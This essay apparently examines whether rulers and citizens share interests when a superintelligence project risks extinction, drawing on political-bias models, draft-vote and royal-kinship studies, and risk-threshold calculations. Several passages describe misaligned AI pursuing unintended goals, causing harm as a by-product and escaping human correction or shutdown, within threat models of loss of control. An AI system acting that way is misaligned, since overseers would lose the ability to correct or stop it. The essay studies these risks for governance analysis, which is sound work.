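# Shared exposure to extinction and the gap between rulers' and citizens' interests in AI risk

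## The argument and its parts

Shared exposure is the condition in which a ruler and the ruler's citizens face the same worst outcome and neither can escape it. A ruler here is the person or small group that decides whether a state takes a large risk. The idea comes up in debates over artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers think a sufficiently capable AI system could end human life, including the lives of rulers. In most other national ventures, rulers and citizens have different things at stake. The ruler gains much of the power and credit when a venture goes well, while citizens live with a result they didn't choose and suffer most of the harm when it goes badly. Shared exposure would close part of that gap. How much it would close is a question about incentives, which can be studied without settling how likely an AI catastrophe is.

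A head of government may be able to speed up or hold back a national project to build superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Success might bring dominance over every rival state, but failure might mean that people permanently lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a numerical example of such a choice in *The Manhattan Trap*. The United States sees a 90 per cent chance that it can control the system and a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system instead, leading either to loss of control or to a decisive Chinese military advantage, which the United States considers equally bad. A state that puts its own survival first therefore builds the system, despite the risk to humanity.

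Katzke and Futerman go on to argue that two well-informed states would both prefer mutual restraint, but in modelling the race they treat each state as one actor with one set of interests. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make the same simplification in the two-state model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and list it among the model's limitations. They note that a governing party is also competing at home to stay in power, which can conflict with the nation's long-term interest. The example changes if the decision-maker is a person rather than a state. The head of government who approves the project dies with everyone else if the 10 per cent risk is realised, but Chinese dominance might cost that person office or liberty while many citizens lived much as before, so "equally bad" may be true only for the ruler.

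### The premises

The case for thinking that shared exposure brings rulers and citizens together runs in five steps.

1. Rulers collect private payoffs from a successful venture: power, office, fame and other gains that do not go to citizens.
2. Ordinary national losses, such as a lost war or a ruined economy, fall mostly on citizens.
3. Extinction falls on everyone, the ruler included.
4. Nobody can insure against extinction.
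5. Where a venture risks extinction, the interests of rulers and citizens therefore converge on the downside and diverge mainly on the upside.

Superintelligence could bring unusually large private gains to those who control it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, and that a successful coup would become far more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

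Wealth may divide people less than power does. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2024) considers two parties dividing a stock of resources that AI expands a thousandfold. If each starts with half, an equal split gives each 1,000 times what it has now, while seizing 90 per cent would give one party 1,800 times. The extra wealth is worth little to a party already that rich, and fighting for it could mean losing everything. But Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". Economic growth does not create more power over other people, and the private benefits that set a ruler apart from a citizen consist largely of such power.

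The claim about ordinary losses is an instance of the principal-agent problem, in which an agent (here the ruler) makes decisions on behalf of principals (here the citizens) who bear the result. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on how rapid AI progress could set off a global conflict, describes a leader who may choose war because they would gain its benefits without suffering its harms. The economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli call this mismatch political bias, which they define as the ruler's share of the gains divided by the ruler's share of what is at risk. Elections and the need for loyal soldiers and officials normally limit it. According to the essay, AI could weaken those limits, since dictators might hope to rule without support from other people and elected leaders might come to believe that elections will not decide their future.

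Unlike defeat in a war, extinction would harm both sides. Roussel and colleagues describe uncontrolled superintelligence as a public harm because it threatens the developer and the rival alike. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) uses the economic term "non-excludable" for this harm, meaning that no group can be protected from it, even the group that won the race. The same paper acknowledges that someone who expects to win may still prefer racing to a cooperative arrangement with smaller or more widely shared gains.

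Insurance here means any arrangement that makes a bad outcome less bad for the person who holds it. A fire policy does this by paying money. Rulers can also have foreign bank accounts, promises of asylum and bunkers, and they can usually obtain more of these protections than citizens can. These arrangements only work if the holder is alive and money, asylum or shelter is still useful, so they give rulers no protection if a misaligned AI kills everyone.

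People have drawn versions of this conclusion for some time. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in remarks reported by MIT Sloan that "we're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat," and inferred that people ought to be able to cooperate against it. GZERO Media (2025), introducing a later interview with Hinton, described preventing an AI takeover as one of the few matters on which governments might agree. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, bases the hope of cooperation between the two countries on a "shared instinct for self-preservation".

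These claims are about rival states, and they could be true even of governments that cared only about their nations and not about their own members' survival. A claim about rulers and citizens must also account for rulers' personal stake. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that countries that understood the threat would want to join a treaty and help enforce it "out of fear for their own lives". On that view, even a ruler indifferent to citizens has a reason to protect them, because rulers can protect themselves only by protecting everyone.

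### Misaligned AI, loss of control and extinction

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. Rendall and colleagues think the most important danger is harm as a by-product, which requires no hostility. A system might, for instance, consume resources that people need to live. Unintended goals can arise when designers specify the wrong objective, or when training rewards the right behaviour without revealing why the system behaves that way. In the second case, the system may behave quite differently in use.

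Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a similar test of whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Misalignment is one cause among others. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that sufficient disruption alone could make humanity lose control, without any AI gaining it.

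Loss of control does not have to end in extinction either. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, but says that even the impossible cases vary in severity, from dystopian futures to the complete marginalisation of humanity. Some of these would be survivable catastrophes, meaning disasters that kill, impoverish or disempower many people but leave some alive, perhaps including the rulers.

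Only extinction guarantees that ruler and citizen share the same fate, and models of AI races tend not to separate it clearly from other catastrophes. Roussel and colleagues assign a racing state a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. They defend that figure by noting that median forecasts of total human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and that their higher number also covers outcomes such as permanent loss of human control and irreversible subversion of institutions. Taken at face value, these figures imply that most of the danger in their model lies in outcomes that a ruler might live through. The ruler might still fare badly in them, having more power to lose than anyone else, but the claim that nobody escapes is no longer enough to show that ruler and citizen have the same interest in avoiding them.

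### Why global war belongs beside misaligned AI

Writers on AI risk often discuss loss of control together with war between great powers, partly because a race to build superintelligence could cause such a war. If a state is about to acquire something that would leave its rivals helpless, they may attack while they still can. The leading state could promise restraint, but its rivals would have little reason to trust the promise, because nobody could later punish the state for breaking it. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might strike data centres and chip factories in the hope of keeping the war limited. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave people less time to decide in a crisis.

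The other reason is scale, since an all-out nuclear war could reach capital cities and kill the people who ordered it. That makes it the nearest familiar case of a decision whose worst result falls on rulers and citizens alike. Greminger quotes the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, which says governments should treat extinction from AI alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

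The two dangers still differ in ways that affect shared exposure. According to *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a nuclear war would more likely than not fall far short of killing everyone and leave most technological progress intact. When some people live and others die, survival depends partly on shelter and early warning, and rulers are likely to have the best of both.

A war also has a human enemy, whose purposes a ruler can try to understand. Human enemies can accept a surrender or agree to a ceasefire, and threats can deter them. They may also single out a ruler for killing, which puts the ruler in more danger than most citizens. A misaligned superintelligence might have no use for a surrender and might not care who holds office. Evidence about how leaders behave under the threat of nuclear war is informative about AI, but it comes from a setting where leaders could bargain and hope to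 be among the survivors.

### Interests and beliefs

A person's interest in an outcome is how it would affect them, whatever they think about it, while a belief is what they expect to happen. Shared exposure concerns interests, but it restrains a ruler only to the extent that the ruler believes in the danger. Roussel and colleagues model the cost of losing control as an objective quantity, but acknowledge that players act on their perception of it.

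*If Anyone Builds It* treats this as the main weakness in the case for a treaty. It argues that a country that would defect probably has leaders who "simply don't understand the threat". It concedes that some state might be reckless enough to build superintelligence if AI had a 95 per cent chance of giving its creator great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. But it argues that the real odds are nothing like that, and that building superintelligence would be global suicide. The restraint it expects therefore requires leaders not only to want to stay alive but also to accept a very high estimate of the danger, which many experts do not share.

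Interests also influence beliefs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists confirmation bias and the desire to see one's decisions as right among the things that can blind people to risks, and names money, a positive self-image and the desire for power as possible motives. A ruler who expects a large private benefit has a reason to believe the danger is small. That benefit, which citizens would not share, can therefore distort the ruler's view of a danger that both are supposed to have the same interest in avoiding. Greminger quotes Donald Trump on dominating the future and reports Xi Jinping's call for measures to prevent AI risks, but such public statements are weak evidence of what either man privately expects.

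### A limit on divergence

A ruler who fully believes in the danger may still take the risk. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that most of the harm from extinction falls on others, so anyone who risks humanity for private gain will take more risk than is best for society. In one of its examples, a person is deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model to date and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this model is the dangerous one. The person values humanity's future a great deal, but not ten times more than their career, and deploys the model because calling off the project would badly damage that career.

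That example concerns the gap between one individual and humanity as a whole, including people not yet born. A typical citizen is in much the same position as the ruler, with one life and perhaps a family at stake. Shared exposure could align the ruler's stake with the citizen's and still leave both too willing to gamble from humanity's point of view.

The claim that shared exposure limits how far a ruler's interests can diverge from a citizen's is weaker than the claim that they don't diverge at all. If they didn't, the two would accept exactly the same gambles. A limit requires only that the ruler's own death counts against a gamble, so that private payoffs cannot justify every risk. Suppose that both value their lives equally and that success would make both healthier and richer, while also giving the ruler command over other states. The ruler then has more to win and the same to lose,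 and will tolerate a somewhat higher chance of disaster. How much higher depends on how much the ruler values that extra power, though a ruler who wants to live will not accept near-certain death for it.

Even this weaker claim is open to three doubts. First, a catastrophe may stop short of extinction and leave rulers alive, perhaps still in office, while citizens die or lose their livelihoods. Their interests would then diverge again. Second, rulers may have protection, such as a place in a shelter or an understanding with whoever controls the AI, that gives them better odds than citizens in the same disaster. Third, rulers may wrongly believe they are safe because they trust their bunkers or their advisers' assurances. They may then take the gamble even though they have the same interest as any citizen in avoiding the disaster.

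## How a personal share of the costs changes leaders' decisions

Shared exposure can restrain rulers only if they act differently when they have something of their own to lose. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that a ruler who owns the state loses very little by going to war. Such a ruler keeps the banquets, the hunting and the country houses whatever happens, and so can start a war for trivial reasons "as though it were a pleasure party". Kant expected citizens who decide for themselves, as in a republic, to be very cautious, because they would have to fight the war, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt afterwards.

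Kant also considered a war of extermination, which could destroy both sides and bring perpetual peace only in "the vast burial ground of the human race". In his essay, he forbids such a war absolutely but does not discuss whether rulers who expected to die in it would avoid it without being forbidden.

The historical evidence for Kant's view is mixed. Blank, Dincecco and Zhukov (2017) found that early parliamentary regimes fought significantly more wars in Europe between 1200 and 1800 than absolutist regimes did. This may not count heavily against Kant, since early parliaments mostly represented landowners, clergy and merchants, and few of the people who would do the fighting had a vote. Regimes also differ in how easily they can raise money and armies, so comparing them reveals little about how a ruler's personal stake affects decisions about war.

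### Jackson and Morelli's model of political bias

Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* (2007) turned Kant's observation into a model of two states facing a possible war. The ruler's state has wealth w and wins with probability p, and its rival has wealth v. War costs each state a fraction C of its wealth whoever wins, and the winner then takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. C and G together cannot exceed 1, so a state cannot lose more than it has.

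The ruler has a share a of the state's wealth, which is what the ruler personally has at risk, and would receive a share a′ of any spoils. Wealth is a convenient unit here, but Jackson and Morelli intend the spoils to include power and personal recognition as well. The ruler wants war if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

p × G × a′ × v > [C + (1 − p) × G] × a × w

The left side is the chance of winning multiplied by the ruler's cut of the spoils. The right side adds the certain cost of fighting to the chance of losing G, and applies both to the ruler's own stake. Dividing both sides by a gives:

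B × p × G × v > [C + (1 − p) × G] × w

The ruler's political bias, B, is a′/a, the ruler's share of the spoils divided by their share of the country. The ruler's stake now affects the choice only through this ratio, so a ruler who owns half the country and one who owns a thousandth of it will make the same choice if they have the same B.

Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined wealth. The condition then simplifies to:

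(B − 1) × G × v / (w + v) > C

An unbiased ruler (B = 1) never wants war in this case, because the left side is zero and fighting always costs something. If the two states are equally rich, with G = 0.4 and C = 0.1, the ruler wants war only if B is greater than 1.5.

For example, suppose each state has a wealth of 100, and war is equally likely to leave the ruler's state with 130 or 50. The average is 90, so the country as a whole should stay at peace. But suppose the ruler holds 10 per cent of the wealth and would get 20 per cent of the spoils, a bias of 2. The ruler has 10 in peace and would have 17 after a victory or 5 after a defeat, for an average of 11. Fighting therefore gains the ruler 1 on average, while everyone else's combined wealth drops from 90 to an average of 79.

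Kant's ruler bears a very small share of the costs (a), because war puts hardly any of the ruler's pleasures at risk, and so has a very large bias (B). Anything that makes a ruler suffer more from failure raises a and lowers B. B can even fall below 1, as in Jackson and Morelli's example of a politician who would lose office after a defeat and so gives the losses more weight than the country would.

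However, citizens may have reason to choose a biased ruler, one more willing to gamble than they are, though they benefit only if the other side gives way. In the example with equal states, an unbiased ruler would pay a rival up to 10 to avoid war, and a rival ruler with a bias of 3 would accept exactly 10, so the biased ruler's citizens become richer without a war. If both rulers have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent the war.

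### What total ruin does in the model

Extinction would take everything from both rulers and citizens. The closest case in the model is a war in which C and G add up to 1, so the losing state keeps nothing. Its ruler and citizens then lose their entire stakes, though the ruler's is larger than each citizen's. But B doesn't depend on C or G, so it stays above 1 whenever a′ is greater than a, even in a war where the loser keeps nothing.

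Total ruin can still change the decision, because it changes how biased a ruler must be before war looks attractive. Jackson and Morelli show that this threshold is 1 + 2C/G for equal states with even odds. The first row below is their example, and the other rows apply the same formula to wars that leave the loser with nothing.

| Cost of war to each state (C) | Share the winner takes (G) | Loser's remaining wealth | Bias above which a ruler wants war |
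|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 9 |

In the second row, ruin makes war more tempting because the winner captures nearly everything the loser gives up. In the last two rows, war destroys much of the wealth instead of transferring it, and the ruler with a bias of 2 no longer wants to fight. Jackson and Morelli prove more generally that, for any fixed level of bias, neither ruler wants war once C is large enough relative to G. A sufficiently destructive venture can therefore deter a ruler whose interests still differ from the citizens', because the losses are large compared with the gains. A ruler with a high enough bias would go ahead anyway.

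In the model, one state always wins, but a misaligned AI could ruin both at once. The model also treats losing everything as exactly twice as bad as losing half, which is reasonable for money but not for life. People who would bet half their savings at good odds might refuse the same odds on their own survival, and the threat of death would restrain such people more than it does in the model.

### Legislators with sons of draft age

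Rulers who have more at stake may also differ from other rulers in temperament, ideology or the kind of state they govern, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the stake. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017; revised 2023), a working paper, avoids this problem by comparing legislators who had sons of draft age with legislators who had daughters of the same age. It studies their votes on conscription in the United States Congress during the two world wars, the Korean War and the Vietnam War. Conscription directly endangered only the sons, and whether a child is a boy or a girl is largely a matter of chance.

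The researchers found 248 relevant roll-call votes between 1917 and 1974 and used newspaper reports from the time to work out which side of each vote favoured the draft. The pro-draft side was clear in 140 of them. These votes involved 2,287 legislators, who had 5,737 children between them. The main comparison covers 103 of the votes and the 1,427 legislators who had a child of draft age or up to four years below it. It leaves out the 37 votes on changing the age limits, because a wider age range could make a son liable for longer while making the army less likely to pick him.

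On average, legislators supported conscription 58 per cent of the time. Having a draft-age son reduced support by 7 to 11 percentage points, compared with having a draft-age daughter and the same total numbers of sons and daughters. Among legislators with one son, support was 18.8 points higher if he was just over the upper age limit for the draft than if he was just under it. Among legislators with one daughter, it made no difference which side of that limit she was on.

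The second estimate may be larger because some legislators with daughters would have had sons-in-law who could be drafted. That would have made them more reluctant too, narrowing the gap between them and legislators with sons.

Either result could arise from learning. A legislator with a son at risk might read more about casualties, talk to other worried families and conclude that conscription was bad for the country. The vote would then reflect a better understanding of the harm to everyone. To test this, McGuirk and colleagues followed legislators as their youngest sons passed the upper age limit, and compared them with legislators whose youngest daughters did. Support for conscription rose by 12.7 points within a year. What the legislators had learned about the draft would still have been true, and other people's sons were still liable, so the quick change suggests that they had mainly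 been protecting their own sons. The one-year estimate is imprecise, but support was still about 12 points higher after three years, and that result is statistically stronger.

Legislators with draft-age sons were more likely to oppose the draft, which endangered their families, but they were not more dovish in general. On votes unrelated to the draft, they were as likely as other legislators to side with known supporters of war.

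Having a son at risk did not always bring legislators closer to the public. Conscription was popular during the First World War, and senators who were about to face the voters were more likely than others to support it. Legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election in that period. This penalty had disappeared by the Cold War, when conscription had become unpopular. Leaders who share a danger with citizens have a reason to avoid it, even when most citizens think it worth accepting.

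McGuirk and colleagues estimate that if every legislator had been personally exposed to the draft, 30 of the 88 votes that went in favour of conscription would have gone the other way. These include votes on a 1970 Senate attempt to effectively end the draft and a 1971 attempt to withdraw from Southeast Asia. The estimate is an extrapolation, since nobody can observe how the other legislators would have voted with sons at risk. But it implies that a modest change in private stakes can alter national decisions when many votes are close.

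### Family ties between monarchs

The draft study covers elected politicians, each of whom had little individual influence. Hereditary monarchs had more control over war and often had relatives in the country they were considering attacking. European dynasties arranged many royal marriages explicitly to end or prevent conflict.

Benzell and Cooke (2021), in *A Network of Thrones*, combined royal family trees with records of wars between Christian monarchies from 1495 to 1918. A simple comparison finds no consistent relationship between living family ties and war, but this could be misleading because dynasties had most reason to marry into the families they were most likely to fight. Benzell and Cooke therefore looked at what happened after a relative who linked two rulers died, excluding assassinations, executions and other deaths with a plausible political cause. Most of the remaining deaths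 with a known cause were from old age, illness or childbirth, so their timing had little to do with relations between the two states.

In the 2018 working paper, Benzell and Cooke estimate that the death of a relative who linked two rulers typically raised the chance that their states would be at war in a given year by 1.65 percentage points, from an average of about 4 per cent. The deaths of close relatives who did not link the two rulers had no such effect. The American Economic Association's *Family ties* (2021), which summarises the published version, reports that when rulers were connected only by a marriage between their children, losing that connection raised the yearly risk of war by 9.5 points. Growing family networks could account for nearly half of the decline in European war after 1800.

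It is less clear that monarchs held back because they feared for their relatives. A daughter at a foreign court was a potential hostage, but she could also carry messages, report on her hosts or help settle a dispute before it grew. *Family ties* does not show which mattered most. If communication was the main benefit, the study is stronger evidence for the value of better diplomacy than for the idea that personal stakes restrain rulers.

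Kinship could also give rulers something to fight over. Monarchs who shared a grandparent were somewhat more likely to go to war with each other, although this estimate is not statistically significant. Benzell and Cooke link the pattern to disputes over royal succession. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, a family tie could raise both what the ruler might lose (a) and what the ruler might win (a′). In 1914, Wilhelm II of Germany and Nicholas II of Russia, who both had family ties to Queen Victoria, tried and failed to avoid war through telegrams signed "Willy" and "Nicky".

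Early modern monarchs faced little or no personal risk from international conflict, even when they lost, according to research by the economic historian Philip Hoffman that Benzell and Cooke cite. This supports Kant's description of rulers who could go to war safely. It also means Benzell and Cooke's study cannot show how the same rulers would have behaved if defeat had usually meant their deaths.

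### Giving leaders a cost on purpose

If leaders are too willing to take risks because others bear the consequences, one remedy is to make leaders bear them too. During the First World War, Hubert Stephens, a congressman from Mississippi, proposed making members of Congress subject to the draft. The House rejected the amendment by 130 votes to 86.

In 1981, Roger Fisher, a law professor at Harvard, made a more extreme suggestion in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described in Inverse's *How to Stop Nuclear War With a Butcher Knife and Human Sacrifice*. An aide follows the American president everywhere with the codes for launching nuclear weapons. *A Butcher Knife* (Dietrich Fischer, 2018) explains that under the plan, a volunteer would replace the aide, with the code in a capsule implanted near the heart and a butcher knife in the case. To launch the weapons, the president would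 first have to kill the volunteer by hand.

Fisher proposed that the president should have to kill someone before ordering the deaths of tens of millions of people, so that the president would understand what death was. His friends at the Pentagon were horrified when he described the idea. *roger fisher on proxy murder* reproduces their reply that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment and that the president "might never push the button".

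Fisher's friends raised a real problem. Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy believing that the president might retaliate, and that threat would be less believable if the president visibly could not bring themselves to kill one person. A personal cost can therefore make a leader too cautious, much as fear of losing office can push Jackson and Morelli's bias below 1. Whether the Pentagon's objection holds depends on whether a president's judgment is sound without the knife, and Fisher thought distance from the victims had already distorted it.

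The proposal also differs from shared exposure in that the president would suffer the horror of killing but face no additional physical danger. A ruler might feel that horror out of sympathy for the victim, whereas shared exposure is supposed to restrain even a ruler who has no sympathy for anyone.

### From a relative's risk to the ruler's own death

Conscription exposed legislators' families to a fairly small risk of death. McGuirk and colleagues calculate that a man who registered for the draft had about a 0.2 per cent chance of dying in battle, rising to 1.2 per cent if he served. If this risk to a son could shift votes by 7 to 11 points, a serious chance of the ruler's own death might have a much larger effect, though its size cannot be estimated simply by scaling up the shift in votes. Legislators also had other reasons to oppose the draft, including the risk of injury, a disrupted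 career and the trouble of arranging a safer posting, and some parents would take risks with their own lives that they would never take with a child's.

A legislator's vote also rarely decided the outcome, while a ruler's choice does by definition. Self-interest therefore matters more to a ruler's decision, but it includes the hope of gain as well as the fear of death. Having a son of draft age gave a legislator more to lose from conscription without any new reward for supporting it. Superintelligence might both put a ruler's life at risk and offer more power than any previous ruler has had. The draft study provides evidence about the effect of personal risk, but not about how a leader would weigh that risk against the prospect of such power.

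Legislators could also protect a son without voting against the draft, by helping him join the National Guard or using their influence to keep him out of combat. McGuirk and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a quarter of eligible men from privileged groups served during the Vietnam War. Rulers who fear an AI disaster may likewise look for personal protection before they consider giving up the project. If they believe they have found it, their opposition to the project may fade as quickly as a legislator's opposition to the draft did once his son was too old to fight.

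The danger from the draft was also easy to recognise. Legislators knew how old their sons were, could read the age limits in the bill and had seen casualty reports from the war. A ruler deciding whether to build superintelligence would have only disputed estimates of a disaster that has never happened. The ruler might therefore show much less restraint than those legislators, even if he or she cared as much about staying alive as they cared about their sons.

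## How much risk a ruler and a citizen would accept

A ruler deciding whether to build superintelligence has to weigh the chance of gaining power against the risk of death. Economists usually analyze such choices by calculating expected utility. They multiply how much the person values each outcome by its probability and add up the results.

### The risk threshold

Suppose a project ends in extinction with probability p and otherwise succeeds. For any one person, g is the gain from success and K is the loss from extinction, both compared with that person's life today. Refusing counts as zero here because it leaves life as it is, although a ruler with a dangerous rival may also lose something by refusing. The person should accept the gamble if

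(1 − p) × g − p × K > 0

Rearranging this gives the highest risk the person would accept, the risk threshold:

p* = g / (g + K)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of g to K. If someone gets twice as much out of everything in life, their gain and loss both double and their threshold stays the same, so comparing a ruler's threshold with a citizen's does not require knowing which of them is happier.

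The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured what dominance over other states is worth to a head of government. The citizen gains 1 from success and loses 10 from death. The ruler gains the same 1 from success plus a private benefit of 4, so g = 5.

| Person | Gain (g) | Loss (K) | Risk threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | 1 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Ruler with a private payoff | 5 | 10 | 33.3% |
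| The same ruler, who enjoys life more | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| The same ruler, who escapes half the loss | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| The same ruler, fully protected | 5 | 0 | Any risk short of certainty |

If the risk is between 9.1 and 33.3 per cent, the ruler wants to go ahead and the citizen wants to stop, even though extinction would be equally bad for both. Above 33.3 per cent, both want to stop. Shared exposure therefore limits the risk the ruler will accept, but that limit is still higher than the citizen's. To accept a 90 per cent chance of extinction, a ruler with K = 10 would have to value success at 90, nine times as much as staying alive.

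Holding office may make life more enjoyable, which would give a ruler more to lose. Raising the ruler's K from 10 to 15 lowers the ruler's threshold to 25 per cent, still well above the citizen's. Their thresholds would match only if the ruler's K were 50. The ruler would then have five times as much to lose as the citizen, as well as five times as much to gain.

Protection from the disaster increases the risk a selfish ruler would accept. A ruler might escape half the loss because a shelter offers an even chance of survival, or because survival is certain but life afterward would be worth half as much. A ruler who would lose nothing in the disaster has no selfish reason to refuse the risk, whatever happens to everyone else.

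The gap may be wider than calculated above, because a ruler's power over citizens comes partly at the citizens' expense. If success makes the citizen richer but less free, its value to them might fall from 1 to 0.5, which lowers their threshold to 4.8 per cent. If the lost freedom cancels out the extra wealth, the citizen has no reason to accept any risk.

### Why power matters more than wealth

The private payoff could be money or power, which behave differently when an economy grows enormously. Economists generally assume that each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the one before. A number called relative risk aversion measures how quickly that value falls.

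When this number is 1, utility is the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. When it is 2, utility has a ceiling. Doubling today's wealth provides half of all the benefit that further wealth could bring, the next doubling provides a quarter, and so on.

An example from Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* shows how much this matters. Two parties, each starting with half of today's resources, divide a thousandfold increase. On the scale of the running example, a 1 per cent rise in wealth is worth 0.01 today, and death still counts as a loss of 10.

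| Share of the new total | Wealth compared with today | p* with logarithmic utility | p* with relative risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 times | 40.9% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 1,800 times | 42.8% | 9.1% |

With logarithmic utility, the larger share raises the risk threshold by only about two percentage points. If utility has a ceiling, the larger share makes almost no difference, because 1,000 times today's wealth provides 99.9 per cent of the possible gain. A ruler who expected to become far richer than the citizens, but no more powerful, would therefore accept almost the same risk as they would.

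The formula also shows how little risk is worth taking to get the larger share. Suppose a party can safely take an equal split or fight for 90 per cent at some risk of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, the fight is worthwhile only if that risk is below 3.4 per cent. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the risk must be below about 1 in 25,000. But if victory also brings power worth 4, the second limit rises to 26.7 per cent.

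Drexler uses logarithmic utility for illustration but thinks it overstates how much people would value a second fortune. He observes that most people would care far more about doubling what they have now than about doubling a life-changing windfall. This makes bounded utility more realistic for wealth. Power may have diminishing returns too, but economic growth does not make it less scarce.

### Jones's estimates of tolerable extinction risk

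In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used figures from economics instead of invented gains and losses. In the paper's model, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year without AI and 10 per cent a year with it, but starting to use AI carries a one-time chance that everyone dies immediately.

Jones bases the loss from death on the value American policymakers put on preventing a death, about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000. Jones also assumes that 1 per cent of people die each year and that people discount the future by 1 per cent a year, after allowing for births. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting under these assumptions.

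| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a relative risk aversion of 2, unlimited consumption is a gain of 1 unit and death is a loss of 6, so the threshold formula gives 1/7, or 14.3 per cent. The 7.1 per cent figure is half of that because, on Jones's assumptions, ordinary growth would provide half of the 1-unit gain even without AI.

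Raising relative risk aversion from almost 1 to 2 lowers the tolerable risk from 35 to 4.9 per cent, a larger change than the private payoff causes in the running example. A ruler and a citizen who stood to gain and lose the same things could therefore still disagree about a project because one is more risk-averse.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suspect that people who make decisions about AI are unusually willing to take risks. They note that a few leaders of AI companies might take the gamble for everyone, and that their past success suggests they are less risk-averse than average. The same may be true of politicians who had to take large career risks to reach the top. This is a guess, but if it is right, even a ruler with no private gain at stake would accept more risk than most citizens.

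Growiec and Prettner's estimates vary even more than Jones's. With logarithmic utility, the tolerable risk of immediate extinction ranges from 5.5 to 91 per cent, depending on growth and how much people discount the future. With a relative risk aversion of 2, it never exceeds about 1 in 75,000. This near-zero tolerance results mostly from how they measure consumption. Their figures imply that people start with about 47,000 times the consumption at which life would be no better than death. On the same scale, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, while Jones's figure is six. Jones's 4.9 per cent is therefore the more useful estimate.

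#### Richer and older rulers

Rulers are usually richer than their citizens, so they have less to gain from growth and a more comfortable life to lose. Jones notes that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher living standards. Under his utility function, with a relative risk aversion of 2 and no ordinary growth, someone with average consumption would accept up to a 14.3 per cent risk of death in exchange for unlimited consumption. The figure is 28.6 per cent for someone with half the average and only 1.4 per cent for a ruler with ten times the average.

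On wealth alone, then, the ruler would accept the least risk of the three. The private benefits of power can offset this caution, but they would have to be worth more than about 15 per cent of the ruler's remaining life before the ruler would accept more risk than the average citizen.

The prospect of a longer life could cancel out that caution. In Jones's model, when relative risk aversion is 2, halving the death rate raises the tolerable risk from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Extra consumption quickly loses value for someone already rich, but extra years of life are the same kind of benefit as the years extinction would take.

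A longer life may appeal especially to old rulers. Suppose that success would add 20 years to anyone's life and nothing else mattered. A citizen with 40 years left would accept a risk of up to 20 / (20 + 40), or 33.3 per cent, while a ruler with ten years left would accept up to 66.7 per cent. The ruler would accept more risk because they have fewer years to lose, even though they would receive no private payoff and would die in the same disaster as the citizen.

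#### Stopping partway and paying for safety

A ruler may also be able to stop a project before taking on all of its risk. Jones has a simpler model in which each year of using AI adds 10 per cent to consumption and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. As people grow richer, they value another year of life more, until further growth is no longer worth the risk. With logarithmic utility, they continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a total risk of about one in three. With a relative risk aversion of 2, they stop after four and a half years, become 57 per cent richer and accept a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they never start.

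This gives citizens some reason to hope that success would make a ruler more careful. The same may not be true of power, because a ruler who has gained some power might want the rest just as much. The model also assumes that people can switch the AI off whenever they like, which they could not do after losing control of it.

Someone who accepts a risk can still be willing to pay a lot to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will go ahead and calculates what people would spend to make it safer. In his main case, there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would eliminate a quarter of it. An average American who cared only about their own life would want the country to spend 15.8 per cent of its income on safety every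 year for the decade.

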